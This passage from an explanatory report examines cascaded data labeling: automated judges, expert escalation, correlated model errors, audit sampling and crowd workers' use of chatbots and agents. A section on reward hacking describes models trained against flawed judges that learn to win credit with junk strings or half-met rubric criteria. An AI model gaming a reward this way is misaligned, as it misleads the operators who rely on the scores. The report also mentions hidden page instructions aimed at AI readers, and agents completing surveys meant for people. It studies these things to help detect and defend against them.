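Later work combined people and algorithms. Vandenhof (2019), in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, summarized a model's confident behavior in readable rules and had workers look for cases that contradicted the rules. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) used language-model agents to produce training examples that reduced the number of confident mistakes by BERT, a small language model.

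### When a model trains on the labels

All these searches assume that the set of errors is fixed. But if the labels serve as rewards, the model being trained writes the answers and learns to write more of whatever the judge accepts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Unlike the noise, the biases favor particular kinds of answers, and *reward hacking* occurs when training raises the score through those biases.

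In a cascade, an expert can reject the doubtful answers that the judge escalates. A bad answer is reliably rewarded only if the judge confidently accepts it, so training will probably favor errors that the cascade can't catch. This is an inference, because the two experiments that best show how exploitation develops each used one judge and no escalation.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, investigated which of a judge's flaws a model exploits first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, using another language model to compare its answers with the reference solutions. Such judges sometimes accept junk answers, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of junk, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. At 256 answers per training step, junk that makes up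 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time would earn about 3.1 rewards per step. Junk that makes up 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time would earn about 1.2, so the model should exploit the first kind sooner.

The prediction held in all 12 main runs in which the model exploited the judge. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs. Once one exploit had taken over most answers, it was sometimes replaced by another that the judge accepted more often.

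A more accurate judge could also be easier to exploit. A fine-tuned version of one judge was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the original, but it accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13%. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. They exploited neither on easy problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, so a trick that the judge accepts gains most when the other answers fail.

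The researchers first had to fine-tune the model to produce the junk strings. Without that fine-tuning, it produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers and didn't exploit the judge within 300 training steps. The study is therefore good evidence about which flaw a model exploits first, but not about how often ordinary training leads to exploitation.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied errors that arose in training without being planted. At Scale AI, they trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, and GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, checked each answer against a rubric. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked the criteria that the model being trained had just started to get credit for. The table shows how many of these new credits all three rejected.

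| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but an operator who watched only GPT-4o-mini's scores would have seen steady progress. The stronger judge made the same kinds of grading mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but about a seventh as many. The most common was to give full credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. For the warfarin question, a judge making this mistake would give full credit for "warns about bleeding and suggests an alternative" to an answer that only gives the warning.

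A stronger judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric either. Judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's when they didn't. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness and conciseness declined. Experts who check kept items against the same rubric would miss this decline, so in at least some checks they should judge which answer is better overall.

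Operators can also escalate comparisons during training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, had a fast reward model send only its uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge. This worked better than sending randomly chosen ones at the same cost. But if the reward model confidently overrates an answer, the comparison never reaches the stronger judge.

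A developer using such a cascade might see the escalation rate fall during training. That could mean the answers are getting better, or that the model has learned to give answers the automated judge confidently accepts even if they are wrong. The developer can tell which only by checking answers that were not escalated, and has to repeat the checks on new answers because the model keeps changing.

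### Checking kept items at random

The simplest remedy is to send experts a random sample of kept items. If a share *p* of the kept labels is wrong, the chance that *n* checks include at least one wrong label is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of noticing a 1% error rate, the operator needs

$$
n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1,
$$

or 299 checks. The table gives the number for other error rates, and the cost at $50 per expert review.

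| Kept labels that are wrong | Checks needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | $2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | $14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $149,750 |

If 299 checks turn up no errors, the operator can also be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But the operator learns little about the rate from finding one error. Estimating a rate of about 1% to within half a point takes about 1,520 checks, which would cost $76,000. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports that its methods typically needed about 1,400 to 1,500 checks to establish the error rate to within two points in a collection of 30,908 images, 8.09% of which had wrong labels. These methods let the auditor stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough, which requires roughly twice as many checks as a sample of fixed size.

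Experts' mistakes can make a low error rate look higher. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of items and experts mislabel 2% of the items they check, as assumed earlier for the items the judge keeps. In 299 checks, experts will disagree with the judge about nine times, and the judge will have been right in about six of those cases. The operator would then estimate the error rate at 3% instead of 1%. Sending the nine disputed items to a second expert adds $450 and should remove most of the false alarms.

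Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked labels that a real cascade had accepted without expert review. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. A language model examined the materials for each of its 1,507 tasks twice, looking for inconsistencies. The researchers accepted the label for the 1,400 tasks on which the two verdicts agreed, and experts settled the other 107. Reviewers who hadn't seen the labels then checked 90 of the 1,400, sampling the rarer labels more heavily. They found two errors, which suggests about 12 wrong labels in the 1,400 after adjusting for the uneven sampling.

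That estimate is very uncertain. In the largest group, of 1,134 tasks, the model had found no inconsistency. Reviewers checked 40 of them and found no errors, but that sample can't rule out an error rate of up to 7.5%, or about 85 wrong labels. The two errors did reveal faults in the method. In one, the model's label was based on an incomplete patch and didn't account for a later repair. In the other, the model had applied a vulnerability's description to a function that the description didn't cover.

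An operator can get a more precise estimate from a random sample by grouping the items into bands by confidence and sampling from each band. Choi and colleagues simulated this with 8,000 exam questions. With 200 checks, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points when they sampled each band in proportion to its size, and by 4.6 when they took equal numbers from every band. The method works even when confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence is only used to group the items.

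Choi and colleagues also examined whether a second model could do most of the checking, with human labels used only to measure that model's error rates. Even under idealized assumptions, this saved human labels in only 6 of 56 model pairings on text questions, and in none on image questions. Many of the second models were accurate overall but accepted too many wrong answers.

Random checks are much better at measuring errors than at removing them. In the invented batch, the judge keeps 85,000 items and mislabels 3,400 of them, and 299 random checks would find about 12 of those errors. In a filter cascade, even noticing the errors can be too expensive. In the earlier example of a million posts, the classifier discarded 995,000, including 10 of the 100 real threats. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those 10, moderators would have to read about 258,000 discarded posts, which would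 cost $258,000 at $1 a post.

### Rules, bounties and complaints

To remove errors at a reasonable cost, the operator needs a way other than the judge's confidence to find items that are more likely than average to be wrong. One option is to select items by subject. If every question about drug interactions went to a physician, the warfarin pair would get there even if the judge had labeled it with a confidence of 0.93. Suppose such questions make up 5% of the 85,000 kept items and the judge gets 20% of them wrong. Reviewing all 4,250 would cost $212,500 and find 850 errors, at $250 each, compared with $1,250 each for random checks.

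The operator has to know in advance which subjects the judge handles badly, and software may not be able to identify them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a collection of 400,000 documents sorted into categories. Common programs for finding label errors train a model on the dataset and flag the labels to which the model gives a low probability. This works if errors are rare. But nobody had defined the boundaries between this collection's categories, so the same mistakes recurred throughout. A model trained on those labels learned the mistakes and repeated them with high confidence, and the researchers concluded that only human review could establish the error rate. Similarly, a second judge can flag only the mistakes that it doesn't share with the first.

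A bounty like the one in *Beat the Machine* can reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought of. At a hit rate of 27%, the operator has to verify 3.7 submissions for each error found. That costs about $185 if experts review them at $50 each, or less than $4 if $1 crowd reviews are enough, plus the bonuses. The best use of the results is to write new rules, because one discovered pattern can cover hundreds of items in the batch. But the workers have to see the judge's verdicts, and on a social media platform this could teach people how to get harmful posts past the judge.

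Nobody has to search for user complaints, though someone still has to review them. They help only if the person affected notices the error and has a reason to report it. Attenberg and colleagues point out that a bank eventually learns of missed credit card fraud from its customers, but an advertising firm may never hear about a hateful page that its classifier passed. Someone who received the friendly answer about warfarin would probably be pleased with it. Users also never see the labels in a training dataset, so they can't report errors there. The number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of errors, because the people who complain aren't typical of all users.

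## When automated tiers make the same mistakes

An operator who can't afford many expert checks may use a second automated judge to check the first one's labels. This costs little, but the second judge helps only when it correctly labels an item that the first got wrong.

Suppose two judges each assign one of two possible labels to the same 1,000 items, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, they share about 10 errors and disagree on about 180 items. An expert who settled those disagreements would correct about 90 of the first judge's errors and leave about 10. If the judges share 55 errors instead, they disagree on only 90 items, and the expert corrects 45 of the first judge's errors and leaves 55. Both judges are 90% accurate in either case, so an operator can't predict from accuracy alone how useful a second judge will be.

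### How to measure shared mistakes

A common measure is the *phi coefficient*, the correlation between two judges' errors. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates and *m* is the share of items that both get wrong, then

$$
\varphi=\frac{m-e_1e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}} .
$$

Phi is 0 for the independent judges in the example and 0.5 for the pair that shares 55 errors. Another measure, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), is the chance that both models are wrong when at least one of them is. That chance is 5% for the independent judges and 38% for the other pair.

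When there are more than two labels, two judges can choose different wrong labels, and their disagreement then shows that at least one of them is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa. The observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own answer probabilities, averaged over all questions. The agreement expected by chance is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair would agree.

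### Language models repeat a classifier's confident errors

Unlike JEV, most language-model judges reason in text before they answer. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether this difference leads to different mistakes. They compared JEV and Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight model of the same type, with three fast, lower-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

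Each judge made 5,003 judgments on nine panels of items from seven public benchmarks. Each judgment applied one criterion to one text, such as a chemistry answer, a learner's essay or a chatbot's reply. Two panels had yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly used rating scales.

The researchers took the 12 errors that JEV was most confident about from each rating panel, 84 in all. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these items, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. Some repetition was expected because nearly all the judges tended to rate more harshly than people did. To estimate how much, the researchers checked how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human label. Independent errors at those rates would have repeated JEV's wrong answer only 50.3% of the time.

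| | JEV | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors repeated by the lower-priced models | 96.0% | 86.5% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |
| Confident errors repeated by higher-priced models | 94.8% | 79.8% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 52.0% | 47.8% |
| Largest gain of a cascade over the best single judge, lower-priced fallbacks | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Largest gain over the best single judge of either price level, higher-priced fallbacks | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |

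The excess of repeated errors was largest where JEV was most confident, and a cascade keeps those labels. A cascade can beat its fallback only through kept items that the first tier gets right and the fallback would get wrong, and there were few of these with JEV first. Even the small gains in the table are optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold with hindsight. When they chose thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half, the largest gain from a cascade with JEV first and a lower-priced fallback was 2.5 points.

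The three more expensive fallback models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) repeated nearly as many of JEV's confident errors as the cheaper ones did. However, two of the three were older than their cheaper counterparts, and the study didn't test a flagship model as a fallback. A flagship may do better on questions with a definite answer, as GPT-6 did in the trial by Li and colleagues, where it corrected most of JEV's errors on JudgeBench.

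Disputed human labels could explain some of the repeated errors. In the six rating panels that recorded several raters per item, the raters had disagreed on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors. But the language models also repeated JEV's errors in a separate sample of 12 confident errors on medical answers from HealthBench, 11 of which physicians had labeled unanimously. The models gave JEV's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if their errors were independent.

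Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. On the learners' essays, the raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while JEV and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there. If missing conventions are the cause, rewriting the criteria could correct all the judges at once, which adding another judge couldn't do. They formed this explanation after seeing the results and call it exploratory. Their data don't rule out other causes, such as shared training data or a general tendency to avoid top marks. They also caution that two classifiers are too few to generalize to the whole type.

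### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of judges that votes on every item has the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority label of 100 people.

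The average phi coefficient across the 36 pairs of models was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics, where respondents often resemble one another, converts this into an *effective number of votes*:

$$
n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}
=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=\frac{9}{4.128}\approx2.18 .
$$

Averaging the nine models' votes reduces random variation only about as much as averaging 2.18 independent votes. Five such models would be equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and adding more models could not raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

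The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. In a simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. The best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on two other collections of sentence pairs and on pairs of chatbot answers, but an operator needs labeled items to identify the best model. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped. Having the models reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

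People seem to make less similar mistakes than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks. Kohli drew labels at random from the pool for each item, so the estimate could miss habits that real annotators share. The gap appears in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models' forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

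### Escalating only when judges disagree

Some pipelines keep a label if several judges agree on it and escalate the item if they don't. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 assess each case separately, and GPT-6 Astra decides any case where their labels differ. Kohli's results show how such a rule would have worked with the nine-model panel. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

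| Verdicts of the nine models | Items | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 319 | 290 (90.9%) | 29 |
| Split | 681 | 430 (63.1%) | 251 |

Disagreement is a useful warning, since 251 of the panel's 280 errors were on split items. But the rule would send more than two thirds of all items to the next tier and still keep 29 wrong labels, so final accuracy would be at most 97.1% even if the next tier made no mistakes. Those 29 were 9.1% of the unanimous labels. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that people disagree about, so an ordinary batch would probably have fewer splits.

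Automated judges can also be unanimously wrong when grading proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 attempts at olympiad problems. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed. When only two of the three models had to pass a proof, about one in four of the passes were wrong.

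When one model gives the same answer repeatedly, that is even weaker evidence that the answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 answered very hard science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used disagreement to find mistakes in existing datasets. Two people reviewed up to 100 items on which the dataset's label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. If the original label was wrong and both models made the same mistake, nobody reviewed the item.

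The average correlation between judges doesn't determine how many errors are unanimous. Suppose three judges each mislabel 100 of 1,000 items, with two possible labels, and every pair of judges shares 40 errors. All three might be wrong on the same 40 items, or they might never all be wrong on the same item. The effective number of votes is 1.8 in both cases, but a pipeline that keeps unanimous labels would keep 40 wrong ones in the first case and none in the second.

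Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that language models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. On a mathematics test, all 67 models in the study missed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the size of the gap is uncertain. The share of problems that every model gets wrong also limits accuracy, because no vote or cascade among the models can choose a right answer that none of them gave.

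A more selective rule could reduce needless escalations. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) proposes looking at how automated judges disagree as well as how much. In a test on content moderation, this was better at finding items on which human annotators disagreed. The rule still can't escalate an error on which the judges agree, so an operator also needs to check a random sample of unanimous labels.

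### Whether errors converge as models improve

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Wrong answers matched more often when the two models came from the same company. They also matched more often when the two models were more accurate, even if they came from different companies.

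Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions were only slightly more likely to produce similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

These similarities matter even with a single judge, because a language model usually wrote the answer under review. If the judge tends to make the same mistake as that model, it may accept the mistake with high confidence. Goel and colleagues had judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges favored models that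 made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Both studies are good evidence that the better models of early 2025 shared more mistakes than the weaker ones. They are less informative about the future, because they compared models available at the time and didn't track one measure over the years. They also relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, where a wrong answer key would make two models that are both right appear to share a mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this problem in a task that asks for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%.

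More recent results show that correlated errors have persisted, but not whether they are increasing. In Chen's study, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the average correlation among 15 of the models on a mix of tests was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families, so using models from several companies reduced it only a little. Kohli found an even smaller difference on the sentence task, where each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies.

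### When shared mistakes matter less

If an operator only wants a strong judge's labels at a lower price, correlated errors do no harm and can help, because the strong judge would have given the same wrong label to many of the items the cheap judge keeps and gets wrong. In the main comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, a cascade that started with JEV and was tuned to match the best language model cost less than half as much as that model on seven of nine panels. On held-out test data, its accuracy ranged from 1.8 points below that model's to 1.2 points above. But when the language models judged all of a text's criteria in one call, which made them cheaper, the cascade cost less than half as much on only four panels.

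Sometimes a cheap judge needs no fallback. On 200 of Grayzel's proofs, GPT-OSS-120B matched the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time for a total of 32 cents, while Claude Opus 4.7 matched it 85.5% of the time for $32.45. The sample was too small to show which model was better, but large enough to rule out a large disadvantage for the cheap one. A majority vote of three cheap models cost about five times as much as GPT-OSS-120B alone and was no more accurate. But all of these judges had a correct solution to compare with. Grayzel cites another study in which cheap judges worked without one and were about ten points less accurate than the strongest models.

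The evidence for savings is therefore fairly strong, at least on tasks where the cheap judge has been tested. But agreement with a strong judge doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. If both judges rate the friendly answer about warfarin higher, the cascade costs less but produces the same wrong label as the strong judge.

An operator could instead look for a judge that makes different mistakes. JEV's results show that a different architecture doesn't guarantee this. Goel and colleagues also found signs that Mamba, an alternative to the usual design of language models, may not add much diversity.

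Different training may help more, but the evidence is limited. On the learners' essays, the Decider was right on 47.1% of ratings and the best language model on 29.8%. The essays were also the only panel where the language models didn't repeat the Decider's confident errors more often than expected. The language models were still poor fallbacks, because all 36 of their verdicts on those errors were also wrong, and often even harsher than the Decider's. On this panel, the Decider worked better alone than in a cascade. The Decider also did well on HelpSteer2, but its training data included labels from that benchmark.

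Chen found that combining models helps most when they fail on different questions. On a mix of tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and picking a correct model for each question whenever there was one would have raised this to 96.7%. Four automatic methods for choosing the right model achieved almost none of this improvement. Two judges that make different mistakes may therefore be more useful for finding items that need a human opinion than for settling those items automatically.

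An operator can choose a second judge to catch the first judge's errors by testing candidates on items that experts have already labeled. Suppose there are two possible labels and the first judge mislabels 100 of 1,000 items. Candidate A is 91% accurate and shares 85 of those errors, while candidate B is 88% accurate and shares only 50. A disagrees with the first judge on 20 items and exposes 15 of its errors. B disagrees on 120 items and exposes 50. If experts review each disagreement for $50 and make no mistakes, each error found costs about $67 with A and $120 with B, compared with $500 for random checks. B is less accurate and costs more per error found, but it exposes more than three times as many of the first judge's errors.

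## Crowd workers who use language models

An operator can use crowd workers to check an automated judge's labels, since people tend to make different mistakes from models. A worker who pastes the item into a chatbot and submits its answer removes that advantage.

Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of items and a crowd worker then reviews every label. A worker who thinks independently misses 20% of the judge's errors, so 2% of all items keep a wrong label from the judge. Now suppose that 40% of the workers paste in answers from a model that repeats 80% of the judge's errors. The share of errors that survive rises to

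$$
0.10\times(0.6\times0.20+0.4\times0.80)=4.4\%.
$$

Taking a vote hardly helps when many workers use the same model. With three independent workers, a majority would approve the judge's errors on 1.0% of items. If 40% of workers use the same model and get the same answer from it, that figure rises to 4.3%. Under the unanimity rule from the warfarin example, it would rise from 0.08% to 1.1%.

### Early estimates and attempts at prevention

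In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They collected 46 different summaries. GPTZero, a general detector of machine-written text, flagged only six of ten summaries the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier on summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and 320 that ChatGPT had written. It was 99% accurate on examples outside its training data.

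The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries a probability above 50% of being machine-written, and 15 a probability above 98%, which led to the estimate that 33 to 46% of workers used a model. The classifier also labeled as human all five summaries that keystroke records showed were typed without pasting, which supports the estimate. But the sample was small, and summarizing is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the estimate is weak evidence about other tasks.

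A follow-up the next month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), found a rate of about a third on Prolific. The researchers then divided 720 more workers among nine versions of the task. The table shows the estimated share of machine-written summaries for each version.

| Instructions | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
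|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Don't use a language model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut use by more than 40%, but about one summary in six was still machine-written. Asking workers to use their own words had no statistically significant effect. Among summaries that the classifier labeled human, those from workers who had received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. When asked afterward, only 11 of the 31 workers with strong evidence against them, such as text left over from ChatGPT's web page, admitted using a model.

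### How common it is now

The most direct recent evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to an answer in 1.0% of submissions, with no detectable increase over time, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. At that rate, the surviving errors in the example would rise only from 2% to 2.06%.

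The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, and the researchers didn't have those histories. It could be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. The workers were taking part in research studies on Prolific, so the rate at a data-labeling company could be quite different.

Studies of single tasks have found higher rates. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found signs of AI or other outside help from about 9% of 928 Prolific participants in 2025, despite measures to deter it. Both studies asked for written answers, where a chatbot saves the most effort, so the average across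 all tasks could still be much lower. In the example, a rate of 9% would leave 2.5% of items with an uncorrected error, and a rate of 84% would leave 7%.

An operator's rate of assisted submissions also depends on which workers take the job. Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In a labeling job where each person handles thousands of items, one such worker could affect a large part of the dataset.

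### Respondents with no person behind them

A worker can also hand the whole job to an agent that operates a web browser. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected automation in 11 to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The automated answers looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector.

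*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests and found much higher failure rates, from 6 to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. If the tests caught every agent and people failed them as often online as in person, agents would make up about 4 to 40% of respondents. However, the tests also flagged suspicious pasting, so some who failed may have been people using chatbots.

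Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier for an agent than maintaining an account on a platform that tracks identity, devices and past behavior. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised the recruitment company Prolific. The argument is a good reason to expect fewer agents on well-policed platforms, but it doesn't rule them out. Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch, another recruitment company, has now detected fully autonomous agents attempting its surveys.

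### How detection works and fails

A classifier for machine-written text needs enough text and works best when trained on the specific task. Records of what workers do on the page can be more informative. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open-ended question. They also flagged people who admitted using a model. These rules can wrongly flag an honest person who drafts answers in another program, and they miss someone who photographs the question and retypes the chatbot's answer.

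Disabling copy and paste removes this evidence and may not improve the data. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27% of participants may still have used a model, and 29% gave irrelevant or one-word answers to open-ended questions.

Operators can also hide instructions in the page, using transparent text that tells any model reading it to give an unlikely answer. This catches workers who copy the whole page into a chatbot, but not those who upload a screenshot, because the text doesn't appear in it. A blind worker's screen reader might also read the instructions aloud, which could get an honest person flagged.

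Openly asking for answers without AI can work surprisingly well with commercial agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three agents to fill out a survey that made this request. Gemini and Claude each refused all 30 times, while Perplexity completed the survey 7 times out of 30. Across all versions of the survey, Perplexity disclosed its use of AI in 27 of the 28 surveys it completed. An agent built to deceive would presumably be less cooperative.

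### Labels that leave no text to test

Most of these methods help little with labeling, where a worker may submit only "A" or "B". Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers. Prolific's detector for chatbot use checks only answers to open-ended questions.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, proposed a test that needs only the labels. It belongs to a family of methods called *peer prediction*, which score workers by comparing their answers with one another's instead of with an answer key. The operator first has a model label the items and groups them by its label *z*. With two possible labels, a worker's score within each group is

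$$
P(\text{agrees with a peer on the same item}\mid z)-P(\text{agrees with a peer on different items}\mid z).
$$

Suppose the model prefers answer A in each of 100 pairs. Two honest workers each choose B in 30 of them, and 20 of those choices coincide, so they agree on 80 pairs. If their answers came from different, randomly chosen pairs, they would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Each worker's score is the difference between the two rates, 0.22. Someone who copies the model always chooses A and agrees with an honest peer 70% of the time, whether their answers come from the same pair or different ones, and so scores zero. A random guesser also scores about zero.

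Zhang and colleagues tested the method on people's preferences between chatbot answers, after replacing some workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, guessed, or mostly gave the most common label. The method scored an honest worker above a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for a version that ignored the model's labels. On toxicity labels, the improvement was smaller, from 89% to 91%.

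The simulated cheaters who used a model copied every label from it, and real workers may be less predictable. The method worked reliably when the operator's model was the one the cheaters used, but an operator may not be able to identify that model. A worker can also evade the method by forming an opinion and then blending it with the model's label. The score measures what a worker adds to the model's label, so a careful worker who always reaches the same answer as the model also scores zero.

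An operator could add a written question to a labeling task to detect language model use, but the answer may not reveal where the labels came from. Among participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged for suspected model use, 67% passed an easy multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answered the check correctly, so the researchers suspect that some people used a model for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest.

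### What false alarms cost honest workers

Gordon (2026) reports in *Authenticity checks* that Prolific's check for chatbot use in written answers wrongly flags 0.6% of honest responses. Prolific also compared ways of detecting agents by testing them on 125 people and 125 surveys completed by five agents.

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's own check for agents | 100% | 0% |
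| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency between answers | 30% | 15% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Questions people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% |

Prolific was testing its own product, and it found no false alarms among only 125 people, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 2.4%. Even a low rate matters when few workers cheat. If 10 of 1,000 workers use a chatbot, a check with a false-positive rate of 0.6% flags about six honest workers. Even if it catches all ten chatbot users, more than a third of the people it flags are honest. A check with a false-positive rate of 29% would flag 287 honest workers.

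Workers accused of using language models can face serious consequences. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, 44 of whom had seen model-written answers in their crowdsourced data. Of these, 39% had rejected submissions, and the same share had blocked workers. They most often relied on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion as signs. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged typically took longer than the others (607 seconds compared with 372), though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

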